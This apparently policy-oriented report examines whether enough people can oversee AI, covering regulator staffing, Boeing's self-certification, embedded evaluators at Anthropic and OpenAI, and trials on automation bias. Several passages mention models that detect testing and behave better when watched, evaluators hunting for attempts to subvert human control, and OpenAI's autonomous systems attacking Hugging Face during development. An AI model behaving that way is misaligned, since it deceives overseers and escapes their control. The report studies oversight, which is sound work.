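| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; up to £145,000 a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
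| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name; the general federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Its parent department announced a cut of about 3,500 jobs in 2025 | Can keep an AI medical device off the market |

The UK institute is the clearest case of a government paying to close the gap. Its most senior technical posts paid £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. Even so, Anthropic was offering much more for research posts at the time, with advertised salaries starting at around $300,000 before any shares in the company.

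The exemption has helped the institute recruit researchers from leading AI companies. The institute tests new models before their release, but it does so by agreement and can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a launch.

CAISI is in a similar position but has less money. Its first director left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed it that June. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* then reported that Chris Fall would be its new director.

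The FDA must authorise new AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them in the United States, and by mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200. In February 2025 the government dismissed some of the agency's device reviewers, including AI specialists, then asked several of them back within days. Manufacturers' fees partly funded those reviewers, so the dismissals saved taxpayers little.

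The EU's AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. Inspectors can see a high-risk system's documents and training data, and can demand its source code if those prove insufficient. But many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name these authorities, which delays recruitment. The authorities will also have to compete with other public bodies for the same people. In Britain, around half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

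New York City's early experience shows that a thin enforcement staff can miss violations. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The city's consumer protection department checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported finding at least 17 at the same companies. These auditors were not AI engineers either, but they were more thorough, and much of what they needed was on the companies' websites.

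### Auditors and the AI they already use

Accountants have some relevant experience for inspecting AI, since they examine companies for a living and already use AI to do it. But in June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, reviewed how the six largest firms approve their automated tools, including AI, and found that the firms did not formally measure how those tools affected audit quality. In some cases the firms knew how often staff used a tool, but they did not know whether it helped staff find more errors. This lack of evidence about their own tools puts them in a weak position to certify other companies' AI.

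Banks and insurers report the same difficulty. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. Only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 percent said they understood it partly, often because they had bought it from someone else. These are the firms' own assessments, and a firm that overestimates its understanding could have a bigger problem than one that admits to gaps.

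*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examined 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in their regulatory filings. Only 24, about a third, reported a formal policy for governing it. The true share is probably higher, since a firm can have a policy and leave it out of its filings. The paper also reports that 88 percent of finance professionals have no working governance framework for AI agents, but that figure comes from a LinkedIn poll of self-selected respondents and deserves little weight.

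Aldridge and Krawciw's explanation is more useful than their poll. After the financial crisis, American bank supervisors told banks to have each model independently validated and then rechecked from time to time. This works if the model stays the same between checks. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on a vendor's component. If the vendor updates the component, the fund's risks can change without triggering an alarm, because no single part is broken. Even if an auditor validated the model properly in January, the validation may be wrong by March. More training for the auditor wouldn't fix this, though continuous monitoring might.

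### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

A regulator that lacks the staff or knowledge to check everything can delegate some of the checking to the company's experts. The best-documented failure of this kind of delegation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was simple compared with modern AI, but Boeing understood it far better than the regulator did.

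The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had authorised Boeing to appoint its own employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

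The House of Representatives' transportation committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities all investigated. Between them they established how a dangerous design got through:

1. Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system. It would act only in rare conditions at high speed, and move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.
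2. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not.
3. The FAA left it to Boeing's unit to approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS.
4. Back in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the House committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

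The skill to spot the danger existed, but it was inside Boeing, and the people who had it answered to Boeing's managers. In an internal survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Better engineers at the FAA might have asked why so powerful a system relied on one sensor. But they would first have had to know how powerful it had become. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

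A lack of information does less to explain the FAA's response between the two crashes. After the first, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. When the second crash happened five months after the first, the FAA had the analysis and the legal power to ground the aircraft but had not done so.

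In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. It did not abolish delegation, and the record does not clearly show that it should have. The FAA has relied on company engineers for decades, during which flying became far safer, and investigators who begin with two crashes will see the arrangement at its worst.

Europe's AI Act delegates even more oversight to companies than the FAA did. For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance and no outside body checks the result before the system goes on sale.

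### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most capable AI systems are inspected mostly by private groups that the company invites in. OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4. Testers usually saw a model when it was nearly finished, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that may be too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, which testing a model doesn't reveal. Some models can also detect testing, so they may behave better in tests than in use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself. Still, the paper's first point is hard to dispute after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging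 Face during development in 2026.

That attack helped change company policy. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. This is the same skill gap that this report covers, and Anthropic proposes to close it by giving evaluators information as much as by training them.

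METR has already used deep access to disagree with a company it was reviewing. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing its own research and development was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A legislator's aide working from public documents could not have reached that conclusion, and a contractor afraid to contradict the company might not have published it.

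Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted key evidence from the companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table describing what it could not discuss. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the UK Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the committee could not have the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

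OpenAI's programme began later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to subvert human control, in training, in tests and in the company's own use.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
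- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good choices but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

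Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

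The Boeing case suggests that Von Arx is right to care about conversations, because the most important fact about MCAS was something employees knew and did not pass on. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is better than silence, but the public would learn only that Apollo had heard something.

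### Who picks, pays, limits and dismisses the evaluator

The terms differ enough to be worth setting side by side, with Boeing's old system for comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Boeing's representatives before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them? | Anthropic picked METR | OpenAI picked Transluce and approves each person | Boeing |
| Who pays them? | METR; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Boeing |
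| Who limits what they see? | Anthropic | OpenAI, request by request | Boeing |
| Who controls what they publish? | METR, subject to redactions; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | They reported to Boeing and the FAA, not the public |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic | OpenAI need not renew it after six weeks | Boeing or the FAA |
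| Who can act on a finding? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The FAA |

The embedded evaluators have advantages over Boeing's representatives. They work for somebody else, publish under their own names, and can tell readers what the company withheld. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list every access request that OpenAI turns down. An unredacted copy of its findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a company's unreleased models may be its most capable.

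In other ways, METR and Transluce are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who acted for an agency that could ground an aircraft. If either finds something alarming, it can tell the company, and perhaps the public, then wait for the company to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is normal for security flaws, but it is less obviously right for a finding that the company broke its own safety rules.

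Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison is good for access but poor for authority, because a bank cannot choose its examiners, dismiss them or decide which files they read. American national banks pay for their examiners through compulsory fees, so who pays may matter less than people assume.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

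The objection about authority seems correct, and METR would probably not dispute it. METR had said earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. The objection about closeness is harder to resolve, because few people understand frontier models without having worked at or near the companies that build them. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave hardly anyone qualified, at least for now. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which may be more realistic.

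### Outside auditors by 31 December

The number of inspections is about to grow. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

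A listed company picks and pays its financial auditor too, but the auditor needs a licence, follows detailed rules on independence, and answers to a regulator that inspects its work. Even so, the American audit regulator found significant deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, although it picks risky ones to inspect. The outside auditors of AI companies will start with almost none of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

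Accenture, a huge consulting firm, can recruit on a scale that a nonprofit can't, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation work. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its own staff on Claude. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited had the same problem, and Congress restricted the practice after Enron collapsed.

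Whether there are enough qualified auditors depends on what the companies accept as an audit. Large professional firms have thousands of people who could learn to review paperwork, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced a credential in AI auditing in 2025. But very few people seem qualified to search a training run for signs that a model is deceiving its makers. METR is already working at two of the six companies. If each company needed three teams of six, to cover misuse, loss of control and security, the total would be 108 people who know frontier models well and don't work for the companies that build them.

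Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each evaluator, including computing, that would pay for 800 people. But people new to the work would still lack experience in January, and some of the quickest to hire will be those who already inspect AI for governments. If private evaluators pay nearly as much as AI companies, the UK institute's special allowance may no longer be enough to keep its staff.

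## Does training make people better overseers?

Training is the usual remedy when too few people are qualified for a job. In the European Union, Article 4 of the AI Act also makes it a legal duty for organisations of any size that provide AI systems or use them professionally. The duty covers a marketing team with a chatbot as well as a hospital with a diagnostic system.

### What employers must do under Article 4

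Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) reports that from February 2025 the EU AI Act required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act did not define "sufficient", and the guidance in the European Commission's *AI Literacy* gave employers a lot of freedom. They did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain certificates, and an internal record of training was enough. But asking staff to read a system's instructions would often fall short. A company whose staff wrote advertisements with ChatGPT had to tell them about risks such as hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

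In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the employers' duty and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. Parliament refused, and its weaker version of the duty became law almost word for word, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Since July 2026 employers have had to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union argued in the amending regulation that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies most. These reasons are fair for a florist with a chatbot but weaker for a hospital. However, Article 26 will require more of hospitals and other users of high-risk systems from December 2027.

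The old wording aimed at a result, as far as employers could achieve it, while the new wording is about effort. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that employers work out who uses which systems and with what risks, then train staff in the basics of AI, the organisation's own systems and finally each person's role. The regulator also suggests checking periodically whether the training met its goals, and warns that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone comes to harm. None of the recommended measures is compulsory, so many employers will probably comply by running a course and keeping an attendance list.

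Training can increase people's knowledge of AI, their confidence, or the rate at which they catch an AI's errors. Overseers need to catch errors, but many studies test only knowledge and confidence because these are much easier to measure.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether trained doctors catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. That is far more training than most employers are likely to provide.

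Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three doctors then graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
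|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three included errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases that had them. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants used it, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

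The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Doctors without it might have done worse. But 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation, did not make these doctors reliable at catching errors that could have harmed a patient.

### Lessons with and without practice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned pupils in their last year of school to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They followed the wrong advice in 52.1 percent of cases, and reading the text did not reduce this. The text may have made pupils reject more of the correct advice, according to the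 University of Warwick's summary of the study.

An AI literacy lesson also failed to improve accuracy in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), where people ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario and then discussed the ranking with an AI assistant. The more mistakes people made in their first ranking, the more mistakes the assistant's advice contained. When the assistant repeated people's errors, their final rankings were worse. A general lesson about AI is little help because the advice looks like independent confirmation.

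*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models fail, then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Half of the prompts the researchers suggested left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody had told the pupils this.

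Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, while those who had not accepted 66.7 percent. When workshop pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their marks were modestly higher.

The study was less rigorous than a randomised trial. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the 116 who remained may not have been typical. The pupils also had only two days to forget what they had learned. Unlike Puppart and Aru's text, the workshop gave pupils practice in judging answers. This could plausibly explain the better result, although the two studies also differed in their pupils' ages and tasks.

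### Warnings, explanations and delays

An employer can also change what people see when they make a decision, and the cheapest way is to add a warning. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting for *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. In one experiment, participants learned either how often the AI was right or how often it was wrong. Although the information was the same, emphasising the errors worked better.

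Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau got a less encouraging result when they asked people to be sceptical of an AI that helped them classify geometric shapes. They deliberately made the AI's advice worse during the experiment. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that urging scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. This may be because people respond to a general warning by rejecting good advice along with bad.

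A warning about a particular case shows people where to direct their doubts. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 doctors with AI training, again using six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

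That is a useful gain for doctors who had already taken a course. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. The lights may also work less well in practice, because researchers planted the errors in the trial, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* resisted a wrong verdict better than lay people did, but when the AI added written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn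 to disregard poor recommendations after several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often find the most effective versions frustrating. Frustrated staff may type in any answer to get past the screen.

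Committing to an answer first should help overseers only if the AI can't see that answer. Otherwise the AI may repeat their errors back to them, as the assistant did in the survival task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made users wait 15 seconds before finalizing their decisions, but it also gave them an explanation to read, so the effect of the wait alone is unclear.

### Literacy and overconfidence

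People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they do with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of AI. Participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

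In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, researcher Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. Another possibility is that people who habitually think well of themselves overestimated both their literacy and their performance, since participants rated themselves on both. The study therefore can't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it does show that an employer shouldn't choose overseers by asking who feels most comfortable with AI.

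In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found a different problem. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. The two findings are compatible, because knowledge may make people choosier about when to use AI without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

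Self-rated literacy is a weak measure of competence because people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it, so they can't account for it when they rate themselves. At the French school, pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or what marks they got.

Courses can raise people's ratings of their own AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model going through training gave themselves an average rating of 55.2, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Those ratings don't show whether the participants would catch more errors. People's confidence during a task is no better a guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 percent of cases correctly when their AI tool was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not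 track whether the tool was right.

### Practising on errors

Airline pilots have to demonstrate their competence in regular tests rather than rate it themselves. Under the traditional American rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every year and, about six months later, either pass another check or complete a simulator course. The check includes emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off, which many pilots never experience in service. A pilot who fails cannot fly passengers again until they retrain and pass.

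Simulators are useful for training people to oversee AI, as they are for training pilots, because trainees can encounter in an afternoon errors that might take a year to turn up at work, without anyone getting hurt. Medical schools have begun to try this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through an exercise in an application with a built-in chatbot.

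Airports test security screeners during their ordinary work. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the weapon was fake. A hospital could do something similar by replacing a few of an AI's correct readings with wrong ones, as long as it restores the correct readings before anyone acts on the wrong ones. The hospital should tell staff that it does this, but not when.

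Seeded errors like these cover only the mistakes that someone thought to include, so the best source is a record of errors the system has made. Seeding them often makes people more alert than usual, so the test overstates how well they usually perform, but if seeded errors are as rare as real ones, it may take months to collect enough results. Seeding errors often in a simulator and occasionally at work would offset some of these problems.

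Periodic work without AI tests a different skill, managing when the machine is off or has missed something. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Fact-checkers may need similar practice, since people who had relied on AI to verify news became 15 percent worse at spotting fake stories unaided, according to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether AI causes deskilling, but an employer that keeps records of unaided work will at least find out if its staff are getting worse.

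### Scoring a test with seeded errors

A useful score has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject.

Suppose a radiologist reviews 200 AI readings, 40 of which the hospital has deliberately made wrong. She rejects 30 of the 40 wrong readings, a hit rate of 75 percent, and 8 of the 160 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

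Psychologists combine the two in a measure of how well someone can tell the two kinds of reading apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who is only guessing has a d′ of 0. The radiologist scores 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3.

Suppose she takes one of two courses. One consists of warnings to distrust AI, and the other of practice on real errors from this system. The last column shows how many errors would remain if she reviewed 1,000 AI readings, 100 of them wrong, and every reading she rejected were reversed.

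| | Wrong readings rejected | Correct readings rejected | d′ | Errors left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2.3 | 70 |
| After the course in distrust | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 2.3 | 145 |
| After practice on real errors | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2.9 | 55 |

Both courses raise her hit rate to 90 percent, but the course in distrust leaves her d′ unchanged. She is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and just objects more often, so her review now adds more errors than it removes. A hospital that measured only errors caught would miss this difference. It might still prefer the course in distrust if a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look, but it should know about the added errors when it chooses.

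Before any course, her review reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than 6.3 percent of the time. That threshold is 14.3 percent after the course in distrust and 5.3 percent after practice.

Scores also vary by chance. Someone who catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, or 75 percent, could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent. A rise from 30 to 36 could easily be luck, so one person's results can't show that a course works. The evidence would be much stronger if ten radiologists took the test before and after the course and improved by the same amount on average.

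### Checklists and experiments

Tests like this take time and skill to design, so employers and inspectors will be tempted to use checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches and gives examples of what a checklist based on Article 14 might include, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training on the system's capacities and limits, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick these off quickly without knowing whether the overseer has ever caught an error.

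Qazi's 2025 trial shows that such a checklist can prove little. An auditor could have recorded that all 44 doctors had been trained in what language models can do and in critical evaluation, and that all were free to ignore ChatGPT. The doctors given flawed advice still did much worse.

Experiments measure oversight directly. Overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. But Langer and colleagues warn that this requires people trained in psychology or in how humans use computers, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat the experiment whenever the AI or the staff change. Small companies would find such experiments hard to afford.

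Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as it would have been for the doctors in Pakistan. It would be safer to choose the method by how much harm a missed error could do. A checklist is enough for a chatbot that drafts advertisements, while an AI that reads cancer scans justifies an experiment.

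An article in The Parliament Magazine, published before the AI Act passed, proposed making randomised trials of human oversight part of the approval process for high-risk systems. If overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody would be allowed to use it in that form. This would put much of the cost on the system's maker, which could run one large trial instead of leaving hundreds of hospitals to run small ones. The large trial wouldn't show whether a particular hospital gives its overseers enough time, so hospitals would still need local tests.

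Local tests need not take much time. At a minute per reading, the 200-reading test would take a radiologist three hours and twenty minutes. Repeating it after every monthly update would take 40 hours a year, which few hospitals could spare. A hospital could instead run the full test once a year and after major updates, and plant two or three errors a week in normal work to get an early warning if people stop noticing them.

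## Can a less skilled person check a more skilled system?

A hospital that plants errors among an AI's readings has to know which readings are wrong. It can usually tell, because some of its staff read scans as well as the AI does or because a later biopsy shows the answer. Oversight is harder when an AI knows more about a subject than anyone available to check it. AI researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and philosophers studied a version of it long before them.

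### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. This is difficult because many of an expert's statements are "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But an esoteric statement can later become "exoteric", meaning that anyone can check it. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists could assess it in 2001, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking at the sky.

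Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use. The last column considers how well each works for AI.

| Evidence | With human experts | With AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | An expert who answers every objection, when the rival cannot, probably knows more. Smooth delivery is a poor sign | Weaker, since a chatbot can write fluently for either side |
| Agreement among experts | Counts if they reached their views at least partly independently | Worth little between copies of one model |
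| Appraisals by other experts | Degrees, licences, reputation | Test results and outside evaluations, which a new version can make obsolete |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | Who built the system and what they gain |
| Track record | Perhaps the best evidence, but often hard to get | Easier to collect, but only where the right answers eventually become known |

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that peer review, professional rewards and penalties for dishonesty support human experts' credibility, and they want similar institutions for AI. They also warn that an AI's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story written to fit an answer it had already reached. This possibility makes an AI's arguments weaker evidence than a human expert's.

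Philosophers dispute whether an AI can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that it cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that people can have grounds to trust an AI without first showing that it is an expert. An overseer can leave the question of expertise open, because a record of the AI's right and wrong answers is useful either way.

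Agreement is the evidence most likely to mislead people about AI, because asking several systems the same question is so easy. Suppose two systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and the overseer has no idea of the answer. If one system answers yes, then yes is 80 percent likely to be right. How much a yes from the second system adds depends on this ratio:

P(second says yes | first says yes and is right) / P(second says yes | first says yes and is wrong).

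If the systems make their errors independently, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and yes becomes 94 percent likely. If the second system is a copy of the first, it agrees whether the first is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and yes stays 80 percent likely. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors but is still right 80 percent of the time overall, the ratio is 1.75 and yes becomes 88 percent likely.

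Goldman's argument relies on the general principle that experts who depend on each other add no evidence. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that this is not always true. For example, a follower who chose a guru carefully provides some evidence that the guru is good. This objection barely applies to copies of a model, since they did not choose each other.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects more broadly that novices would need real expertise to use Goldman's evidence well. That seems right about arguments, because it takes some knowledge to tell whether an expert has answered an objection or only seemed to. The objection is less convincing about track records, since a novice can count correct eclipse predictions without knowing any astronomy.

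### When checking is easier than producing

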